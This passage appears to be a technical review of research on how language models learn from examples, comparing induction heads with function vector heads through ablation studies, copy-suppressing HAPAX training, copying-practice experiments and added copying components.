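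The word tasks avoid this problem and require looser matching. In the two-label version, a prompt ending in "mango shark" could not include the example "mango monkey", so the model had to use the categories. Removing the heads that best match identical tokens worsened performance on this task, even though the useful matches are between different words. This supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that the same heads can do both exact and looser matching.

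Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only part of their attention. In the word tasks, they stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed others of its own category. At "mango", for example, the heads could no longer attend to animals that had followed other fruits, and at a colon, they could no longer attend to the earlier labels. In the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads, this did roughly as much damage as removing the heads, and accuracy on the four-label task fell to 59.8%. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal in every test.

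The researchers concluded that induction heads match fuzzily. One attention pattern they examined fits this conclusion: a head attended from "grape" to words that had followed other fruits. However, the blocking experiment also removed exact matches, because every colon is the same token. A head that matched colons exactly would attend to the labels, and the blocking would remove that attention too. To isolate fuzzy matching, the researchers needed to block only the matches between different words.

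### Heads that carry a task

The rival explanation of few-shot learning involves function vector heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by hiding the task from a model and checking which heads could restore it:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the capitals of countries, and average each head's output at the last token.
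2. Shuffle the answers in the examples. After "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", the model is less likely to answer "Cairo".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how far the correct answer recovers.

The function vector score is the average of this recovery over tasks and prompts:

score = P(correct answer with the average output) − P(correct answer without it).

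If inserting a head's average output raises the probability of "Cairo" from 10% to 13%, that prompt contributes 0.03.

A function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model. They added the vector about a third of the way through the model and measured accuracy on six tasks, using questions the model could answer when it had ten proper examples. Accuracy rose from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts and from 6% to 58% on prompts with no examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. Given the text "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of X 68% of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

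A function vector averages over prompts with different answers, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question. Todd and colleagues describe it as triggering a task that the model then carries out. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, presumably because too few layers remain to perform the task.

At the end of a prompt, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the earlier examples, as induction heads do. But not all of them behave like induction heads when tokens repeat in other texts.

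### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They calculated function vector scores from 26 tasks and tested the effects of ablation on 19 others. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%.

The two scores were still related. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore tend to remove many function vector heads, even in a model where the top 2% of heads by each score don't overlap.

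To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but spared any in the top 2% by function vector score. They also did the reverse, removing function vector heads but sparing the top 2% of induction heads. In each case, they removed between 1% and 20% of the model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With exclusion, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters, while removing function vector heads still lowered it severely. Removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects in the smallest model, but the gap widened with model size.

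Token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated these ablations in three new models of up to 3 billion parameters and found the same split. Their results also suggest why the measures disagree. In their standard model, removing the top 9% of heads by function vector score increased the loss more than removing induction heads did, except at the first few tokens. But this damage rose early in the text and then mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing.

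Token-loss difference subtracts late loss from early loss, so damage that is the same at both points cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing function vector heads adds 0.30 to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, which leaves the difference unchanged. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.15 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.10, even though removing them harms prediction less at both tokens. A larger effect on token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that a head matters more for prediction overall.

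How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how researchers build it. Kapl and colleagues grew one model by repeatedly duplicating layers of a shallower one, and trained another that runs some of its layers twice. When they removed a large enough share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in these two models than in a standard model. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

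### How the heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function vector heads in training snapshots of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had previously been a strong function vector head.

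The researchers proposed two explanations. Induction may be an early stage that helps a head learn to encode tasks. Alternatively, a function vector head may combine induction with another mechanism, so its induction score falls as its attention spreads to other uses. They noted that the second explanation fits poorly with their ablations, because ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduced few-shot performance.

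Heads may also stop doing induction for unrelated reasons. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models of about 1 billion parameters and found that many early induction heads, including some of the strongest, lost the pattern later in training. So a head that changes from one kind to the other is only weak evidence that the first ability helped it learn the second.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads appeared. Copying may therefore explain the early gains, even if a fully trained large model no longer depends on it. Training a model with copying suppressed can show whether it needs copying heads early in training, which can't be learned by removing heads from a finished model.

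### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure. This explains the contrast with Olsson and colleagues well, since they used token-loss difference and ran their ablations in small models, but it doesn't explain the contrast with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Model size doesn't explain that contrast either. Both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested, so going by the trend with size, removing induction heads should have had weaker effects.

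Overlap between the two kinds of head could explain part of it, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads from removal. Some of the roughly ten heads they removed from Llama-3-8B may have been both kinds. But over half of Yin and Steinhardt's models had no overlap among the top 2% of heads, so we can't assume that Llama-3-8B had much.

The tasks probably matter more. Yin and Steinhardt classed 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive. The model has already learned many of these in training, such as naming capitals or translating words, so the examples mainly have to show which task to do. When the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which category, and it can copy the answer from there.

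Crosbie and Shutova provide evidence for this explanation. They tested ordinary language tasks with ten examples, using meaningful labels such as "Positive" and "Negative" or the labels "Foo" and "Bar". The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they removed the top 1% of induction heads. The last column shows the fall when they removed random heads instead.

| Model and task | Meaningful labels | "Foo" and "Bar" | "Foo" and "Bar", random heads |
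|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, sentiment of film reviews | 2.1 | 23.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, hate speech | 0.4 | 18.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, opinion or fact | 14.0 | 20.1 | 4.6 |
| InternLM2-20B, hate speech | 1.0 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| InternLM2-20B, whether a conclusion follows | 3.6 | 18.4 | 2.4 |

The same heads mattered much more when the labels had no meaning of their own. One exception was InternLM2-20B, which lost only 0.7 points on film reviews even with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels.

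Crosbie and Shutova report that removing 1% of heads reduced Llama-3-8B's benefit from examples on film reviews by 113%. But that benefit was only 2.2 percentage points before the removal, as the model scored 92.4% with no examples and 94.6% with ten.

Few-shot learning therefore seems to depend on induction heads mainly when the prompt itself defines the labels. Ablating induction heads on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, while leaving intact those that also carry task information, would show how much of that dependence comes from heads with both roles.

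### Removing copying heads from a speech model

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether induction heads also matter in a model that produces speech. The model was SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on mixed text and speech. Each prompt contained one or more written sentences with recordings of them, followed by a new sentence for the model to read aloud. A single example improved the model's performance, even when the example shared no words with the new sentence.

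The researchers calculated prefix-matching scores on these prompts instead of on random tokens, separately for text and speech. They took the top 50 heads for each and set their outputs to zero. Half of the heads were in both groups, so the researchers also tested the 25 that were unique to each:

| Heads removed | Effect on reading aloud |
|---|---|
| Top 50 for speech | large fall |
| Top 50 for text | large fall |
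| 25 unique to speech | similarly large fall |
| 25 unique to text | smaller fall |
| 50 random heads | small fall |
| 50 that attend most to other earlier tokens | slight improvement |

Pouw and colleagues conclude that removing the top induction heads eliminates the model's ability to learn from examples. They did not exclude function vector heads from the removal, so some of the damage may come from losing heads that represent the task. The removed heads may also help the model produce speech in general. A speech token covers only 25 milliseconds, so the same token may recur often within a sentence, and the model may need to continue such patterns even without an example to learn from.

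The study also varied how closely the example resembled the new sentence. Sharing words improved performance, but using words with similar meanings, such as "uncle" for "cousin", did not. This is little evidence about whether the heads can match similar text. Hearing "uncle" doesn't help a model pronounce "cousin", so it could recognize the resemblance and still have nothing useful to copy.

### What these tests leave out

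Yin and Steinhardt's result shows that larger models can do without many of the heads that match exact repeats, as long as they keep their main function vector heads. But all of these studies selected induction heads by how they respond to identical tokens. A head that matches only similar text would get a low score and remain in the model, so the result leaves open how much fuzzy induction contributes to few-shot accuracy.

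The ablation would also miss many concept induction heads, because most of them are not among the best at copying random tokens. Others would count as function vector heads. The ablation could also miss the heads that Saanum and colleagues found supplying context to induction heads, since those heads don't need to attend to the next token themselves. To test fuzzy induction, researchers would need to select heads by how they respond to reworded passages, then remove them while leaving the exact copiers and function vector heads in place.

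Another problem with selecting heads as a group is that some may work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models on two kinds of task with hidden rules about pairs of numbers. Of the heads Wang selected for responding to the labels in the examples, some supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

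In one combination, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no effect. A group of induction heads could likewise appear unimportant because its members' effects cancel out. It is uncertain how far this applies to tasks that models do well, because the intact models in Wang's study scored only 55% to 61%, where guessing would score about 50%.

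### Whether carrying a task counts as fuzzy induction

A defender of the original hypothesis could accept all of Yin and Steinhardt's results and still argue that function vector heads are a looser kind of induction head. These heads attend to earlier answers, many had high induction scores earlier in training, and they help the model continue a pattern. On this view, larger models still rely on induction, but they copy the relation between a question and its answer rather than the answer itself.

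Ye and colleagues suggest that an ordinary induction head can be seen as inferring a constant function, which outputs the token that followed last time regardless of the input. Their function induction heads infer a function that depends on the input, such as f(x) = x + 1. In this view, exact copying is the simplest case of inferring a function from examples.

The main objection is that function vector heads encode a task rather than copy an answer. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a function vector helps the model answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The vector also works in prompts with no examples, where the model has no earlier passage to match or answer to copy.

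That last result tells us only about what the heads write, because inserting the vector skips the matching step. Like function induction heads, the heads might still use an induction-like match to find the earlier answers. But an exact match on the colon before each answer would be enough, so this wouldn't require loose matching.

A defender of fuzzy induction could reply that "Cairo" resembles "Athens" because both are capitals, which technically fits the pattern [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B]. But if any shared relation counts as similarity, almost any successful few-shot learning is fuzzy induction by definition, and no ablation could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is testable only if it predicts something about the heads, such as that they attend to similar passages or raise the probability of what followed them.

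In some tasks, a model may need both a function vector and literal copying. Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B the start of an ABA pattern with no examples. Adding a function vector for the rule raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Removing the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy to 65%, so the vector could largely replace their output. Removing the retrieval heads lowered it to 13%, because the model still needed them to fetch the right token from the unfinished line even when the vector supplied the rule.

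## What happens when training discourages or encourages copying

Removing heads from a trained model can't show what the model needed in order to learn. Many function vector heads start out as induction heads. If function vector heads can form only this way, few-shot learning depends on copying during training, but removing the remaining induction heads afterward might do little damage. Ablation can also exaggerate dependence, because later layers have adapted to the copying heads' output. Removing those heads can therefore hurt performance even if the model could have learned the task without them.

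Changing the training avoids both problems. If a model still learns tasks from examples when its training discourages copying, copying isn't necessary for that learning. But an ordinary model may still use copying for those tasks, even if another method would have worked.

### Why penalizing the heads doesn't work

Şahin and colleagues first tried to stop induction heads from forming. They added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss, to penalize attention to the usual position. When they measured the score on random tokens, the model stopped using the pattern on those tokens but still copied in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still repeat random strings because its heads had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position.

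They also reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed three times as many induction heads as usual. When they reset the optimizer's records for those heads too, training stalled.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. A prompt shows "big one zud" as "zud-or-um", then asks for "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example's ending gives "wug-or-um". In a model with 360 million parameters, the researchers penalized ten heads for attending to the misleading ending until they almost stopped, but that ending still affected the model's preference more than the word "many" did, and the model never produced the right form. Training models on documents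 that define endings and then ask for them did teach the models to produce the right form.

### Scoring only what can't be copied

Şahin and colleagues then changed what the model gains from copying. They named their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads the whole text, but training ignores its prediction of a token if the same token has already followed the same preceding token. The loss is

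loss = −(1 / |U|) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens), summing over the positions t in U,

where U is the set of positions that still count. In this example, the tokens in bold don't count:

> the red door opened and the **red door** closed

The second "the" counts because "and the" is new. "Red" and "door" don't, because "the red" and "red door" have both appeared before. "Closed" counts because "opened" followed "door" the first time.

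The rule penalizes exact copying as well as withholding a reward for it. After the second "door", an induction head would raise the probability of "opened" and make the prediction of "closed" worse. The same applies throughout the text, because a token counts only if it has never followed the current one before. Exact copying therefore never improves the predictions that count and often makes them worse, so the model learns to predict a token that hasn't yet followed the current one.

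The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters this way and another in the standard way, both on 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX ignored 31.7% of them. To check whether the model simply had less to learn from, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After those 5,000 steps, the three models differed sharply in how often they could continue a repeated random string:

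| Training | Accuracy on random repeats |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7% |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the standard model's. The gap had been larger at step 5,000, so the model had regained some ability to copy.

Only one attention head in the HAPAX model ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the standard model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads made the token they should have copied less likely, but only two of the standard model's top ten did.

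Some of the remaining matching may be an accident of the starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which included information about previous tokens, from the partly trained standard model and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores rose included two of the three that ended up with the highest scores in the HAPAX model.

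### Learning from examples without much copying

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. The HAPAX model and the standard model differed significantly on 22 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. Average accuracy over all 34 tasks was similar, at 19.5% for the HAPAX model and 20.6% for the standard model. When the researchers left out examples that had the same answer as the test question, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference, and its average accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the standard model.

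Individual tasks show why the second test changes the picture so much:

| Task | Standard | HAPAX | Standard, answer not in examples | HAPAX, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| News topic | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Musician's instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
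| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 11.7% |

In the top three tasks, the right answer usually appears in the examples, so a model can score fairly well by repeating a label that appeared after the same punctuation. HAPAX discourages this repetition. If "positive" has already followed a colon, training skips the next "positive" that follows a colon, and the model learns to predict a different word. That would explain why its sentiment score fell to 17.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

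Leaving the answer out of the examples removes the benefit of copying labels, but it also favours a model that avoids repetition. In a sentiment task, if the answer is "positive", all five examples must be labelled "negative", so a model that picks the label missing from the examples will always be right. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX version scored 86.7% on sentiment when the examples excluded the answer and 28.8% when they didn't. Its better results on all 29 tasks when the answer was excluded may therefore partly reflect a tendency to avoid earlier answers.

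Past tense and translation are cleaner tests because nearly every question has a different answer, and excluding the answer from the examples barely changes the scores. Among the four language tasks (past tense, plurals, synonyms and antonyms) and the eight translation tasks, the HAPAX model did better in all eight cases where the difference was significant. Some of its advantage could come from making fewer wrong copies, but it clearly doesn't do worse at these tasks despite copying much less. Both models were poor at many of the tasks, though. On Polish to English, for example, neither scored above 2.2%.

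Copying didn't help the standard model learn these tasks earlier, either. In two further pairs of 1-billion-parameter runs, when the answer wasn't in the examples, both kinds of model stayed below 3% accuracy until step 3,000 and then improved together. Some of the early rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt saw may therefore have come from copying labels.

HAPAX harmed extractive tasks the most. Among those with a significant difference, it lowered the score on all but one. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1% at choosing the first of three listed words, and from 72.0% to 19.9% at picking out a person's name. The masking rule alone doesn't explain these drops. In "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer "pen" has not followed a colon before, so the rule would not mask it during training. HAPAX therefore also impaired copying that isn't an exact repeat, either because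 the model now avoids reusing words in general or because exact and inexact copying need some of the same heads.

### What the jump in token-loss difference measures

The HAPAX model also lacked the sudden jump in token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues saw early in training. In one of the additional runs, the standard model's score peaked at 0.45 at step 1,600 and settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. This is unsurprising because long texts contain more repeats and HAPAX trains the model not to predict them.

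The standard model provides better evidence. Şahin and colleagues recalculated its token-loss difference using only texts in which exact copying could not predict the 50th or the 500th token. The jump disappeared, and the score became statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump therefore seems to come from induction, which supports part of the 2022 hypothesis. But that induction seems to be exact copying, so we can learn little from it about whether the same heads match similar text.

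The recalculated score leaves out the tokens where exact copying succeeds but keeps those where it leads to a mistake, so it isn't a neutral measure of everything else the models learn from context. Fuzzy induction could also contribute to any remaining improvement, because the score still includes tokens that a model could predict by matching similar passages.

### Similar spelling rather than similar meaning

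HAPAX still rewards some kinds of fuzzy induction. Suppose a text contains "The physician lives in Leeds" and later "The doctor lives in". The second "lives" counts toward the loss because the word hasn't followed "doctor" before. A head that matched "doctor" with "physician" and copied "lives" would improve the prediction. HAPAX also rewards soft context matching when the latest token differs but earlier ones agree.

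Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, which ignores a token if a similar pair of tokens appeared earlier. Two pairs count as similar if each token's initial vector has a cosine similarity above 0.3 with its counterpart's. This rule ignored 52.5% of the training tokens and left the model's accuracy on random repeats 89% below the standard model's.

With the ordinary examples, the stricter model beat the standard one on only 7 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference. When the examples excluded the answer, it won on 16 of 26, but its average accuracy was still lower, at 12.8% compared with 15.1%. It did much worse on some tasks, such as plurals, where it scored 23.9% and the standard model scored 63.9%. The researchers treat the stricter model as a stress test, because ignoring more than half the tokens also removes much that is unrelated to copying.

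How much it tests fuzzy induction depends on which tokens count as similar. On average, the threshold covers a token's four nearest neighbours. Şahin and colleagues report that only 1% of the pairs above it differ by more than three single-character edits. The rule therefore matches "National" with and without a space, but will mostly miss words like "doctor" and "physician" that share a meaning but not a spelling. It also compares tokens one by one and in order, so it couldn't match "potatoes" with "pommes de terre".

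Translation scores averaged 4.3% with standard training, 6.1% with HAPAX and 7.9% with the stricter version. Concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning, had similar scores in the HAPAX and standard models. Function vector heads also formed and still mattered most for few-shot accuracy. These results show that a model doesn't need strong exact copying to learn abstractive tasks from examples. Whether it needs to copy meaning remains largely untested, because training continued to reward that kind of copying.

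An earlier experiment comes closer to testing looser matching. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, removed phrases that follow similar templates within the same training text, as two entries in a price list might. This significantly reduced in-context learning, and the templates mattered more than repeated runs of tokens did. The experiment started with trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which may already have had copying heads. Two phrases with the same template can also share exact words. The result suggests that models learn something from similar passages that they don't learn from exact repeats, but it doesn't show that they use it by copying.

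### Adding practice at copying

If exact copying helps models learn from examples, extra practice at copying might make them better at that learning. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by adding short copying exercises to ordinary training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of an exercise appearing before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions.

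All versions of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some natural text. The models had 130 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

The exercises made little difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best version with exercises averaged 24.3% and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues, the versions performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model without exercises was clearly better. Models without them also predicted ordinary text better at every size. At the largest size, perplexity was 14.1 without exercises and 14.9 for every version with them.

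Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, which in models this small means one head per layer. The table gives the relative change in few-shot accuracy:

| Parameters | Natural text only | Natural text only, random heads | Forward copying practice | Forward copying practice, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
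| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models without extra practice depended on their induction heads the most. Sabry and Belz suggest that practice spreads copying over several heads that can replace one another. Practice could also produce heads that repeat random strings well but contribute little to the tasks. The results for the smallest models are hard to interpret because removing random heads from one of them improved its accuracy by 17%. As in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, some of the removed heads may also have carried information about the task.

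The researchers conclude that copying exercises reliably increase induction-head activity without making the heads more important, but their measurements support the increase only at the two smaller model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained without exercises had 12 heads with positive copying scores, while the forward-copying model had six. Because the forward-copying model had no additional induction heads, its poor few-shot results can't show that additional heads are useless.

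Sabry and Belz compared only finished models, so they could have missed a benefit that appeared early and then faded. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes such a case. Its models first trained on some natural language, then began their main training with what they had learned. Their perplexity was 45% lower than that of models starting from random weights after 10 million words of main training, but only 1% lower after 300 million.

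Most of this head start came from one induction circuit, made up of induction heads, previous-token heads and the first-layer components that feed them. Transplanting only this circuit into an untrained model recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. Starting with a copying circuit helps, but a model trained on ordinary text soon develops its own.

### When copying can't give the answer

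HAPAX shows that models can learn tasks without much exact copying, but not how they do it. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) followed this learning process in small models with two attention layers. Each prompt contained four labeled items and then a new item to label. Three hidden tasks each assigned different random labels to the same items. The model had to learn all three tasks during training, then use the examples to work out which one applied. The new item never appeared among the examples, so the model could not find its label by matching it to one of them.

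Accuracy rose in three steps, and the model formed a different circuit at each one:

| Accuracy | What the model used |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | the new item only |
| about 75% | the new item and the labels in the examples |
| 100% | the new item and the complete pairs of items and labels |

At first, the model didn't use the examples and could only guess which of the three tasks applied. The labels in the examples helped even when the model didn't match them to their items, because they could rule out wrong answers. In a simplified version with two tasks and no repeated labels, each new item has two possible labels. If one of them is already in the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the other must be right. With nine items, the wrong label would appear in the examples half the time, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%.

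This intermediate circuit may also help explain why large models can benefit from examples with random labels. If a model uses only which labels appear, pairing them with the wrong items doesn't affect it.

In the final circuit, a first-layer head attends from each label to the item before it and combines the two, as a previous-token head does. The second layer then attends from the new item to all these pairs. No earlier item is the same as the new one, so exact matching can't select a label to copy. Instead, the model identifies the task and produces a label it learned during training. The circuit therefore keeps the first half of the induction circuit but not the exact matching in the second half. Şahin and colleagues' results show that previous-token heads can persist when training discourages copying, which is consistent with these heads having other uses.

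Minegishi and colleagues also trained models with several heads per layer. In these models, accuracy rose more smoothly, although individual heads still changed abruptly. The HAPAX model's circuits could likewise have changed suddenly even though its performance improved smoothly.

### Giving copying its own component

Another way to reduce the need for induction heads is to have something else do the copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component at the end of the model that points to earlier positions and copies the tokens there. The probability of a next token v is

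p(v) = (1 − λ) p_model(v) + λ p_copy(v),

where p_model is the ordinary prediction and p_copy(v) is the share of the component's attention on earlier copies of v. The model sets λ for each prediction, according to how useful copying seems to be. Training uses the ordinary loss, with no separate instruction about when to copy.

Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and counted any head with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 as an induction head. On a test of 128 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying component had four such heads, while the standard models had 13 to 15. But the models with fewer induction heads were better at repeating random strings. Counting these heads is a poor measure of how much a model copies, because other parts of the model can do the copying instead.

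The new models also did slightly better on ordinary benchmarks, with the average for the standard attention design rising from 62.5% to 63.1%. They improved even at predicting tokens they didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute this to a stronger training signal rather than to other heads being freed from copying to do other work. A model's ordinary output layer passes back only a small part of the training signal, and the copying component gives that signal another route. When they blocked this route but left the component in place, most of the improvement disappeared.

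The component always copies literally, but it can match loosely because it compares vectors from the model's last layer. To test whether it could find information, the researchers trained the models further on questions about short documents. The rest of the model couldn't attend to the documents while answering, so only the copying component could read them. With 500 irrelevant passages added, the models still gave the exact answer to 34–38% of the questions. A comparison model that could read the documents only through its last attention layer answered about 14%, no better than a model without the documents. A question doesn't usually repeat the words that come just before the answer in the document, so the component must be using more than exact prefix matching. It may still rely on names that the question and the document share.
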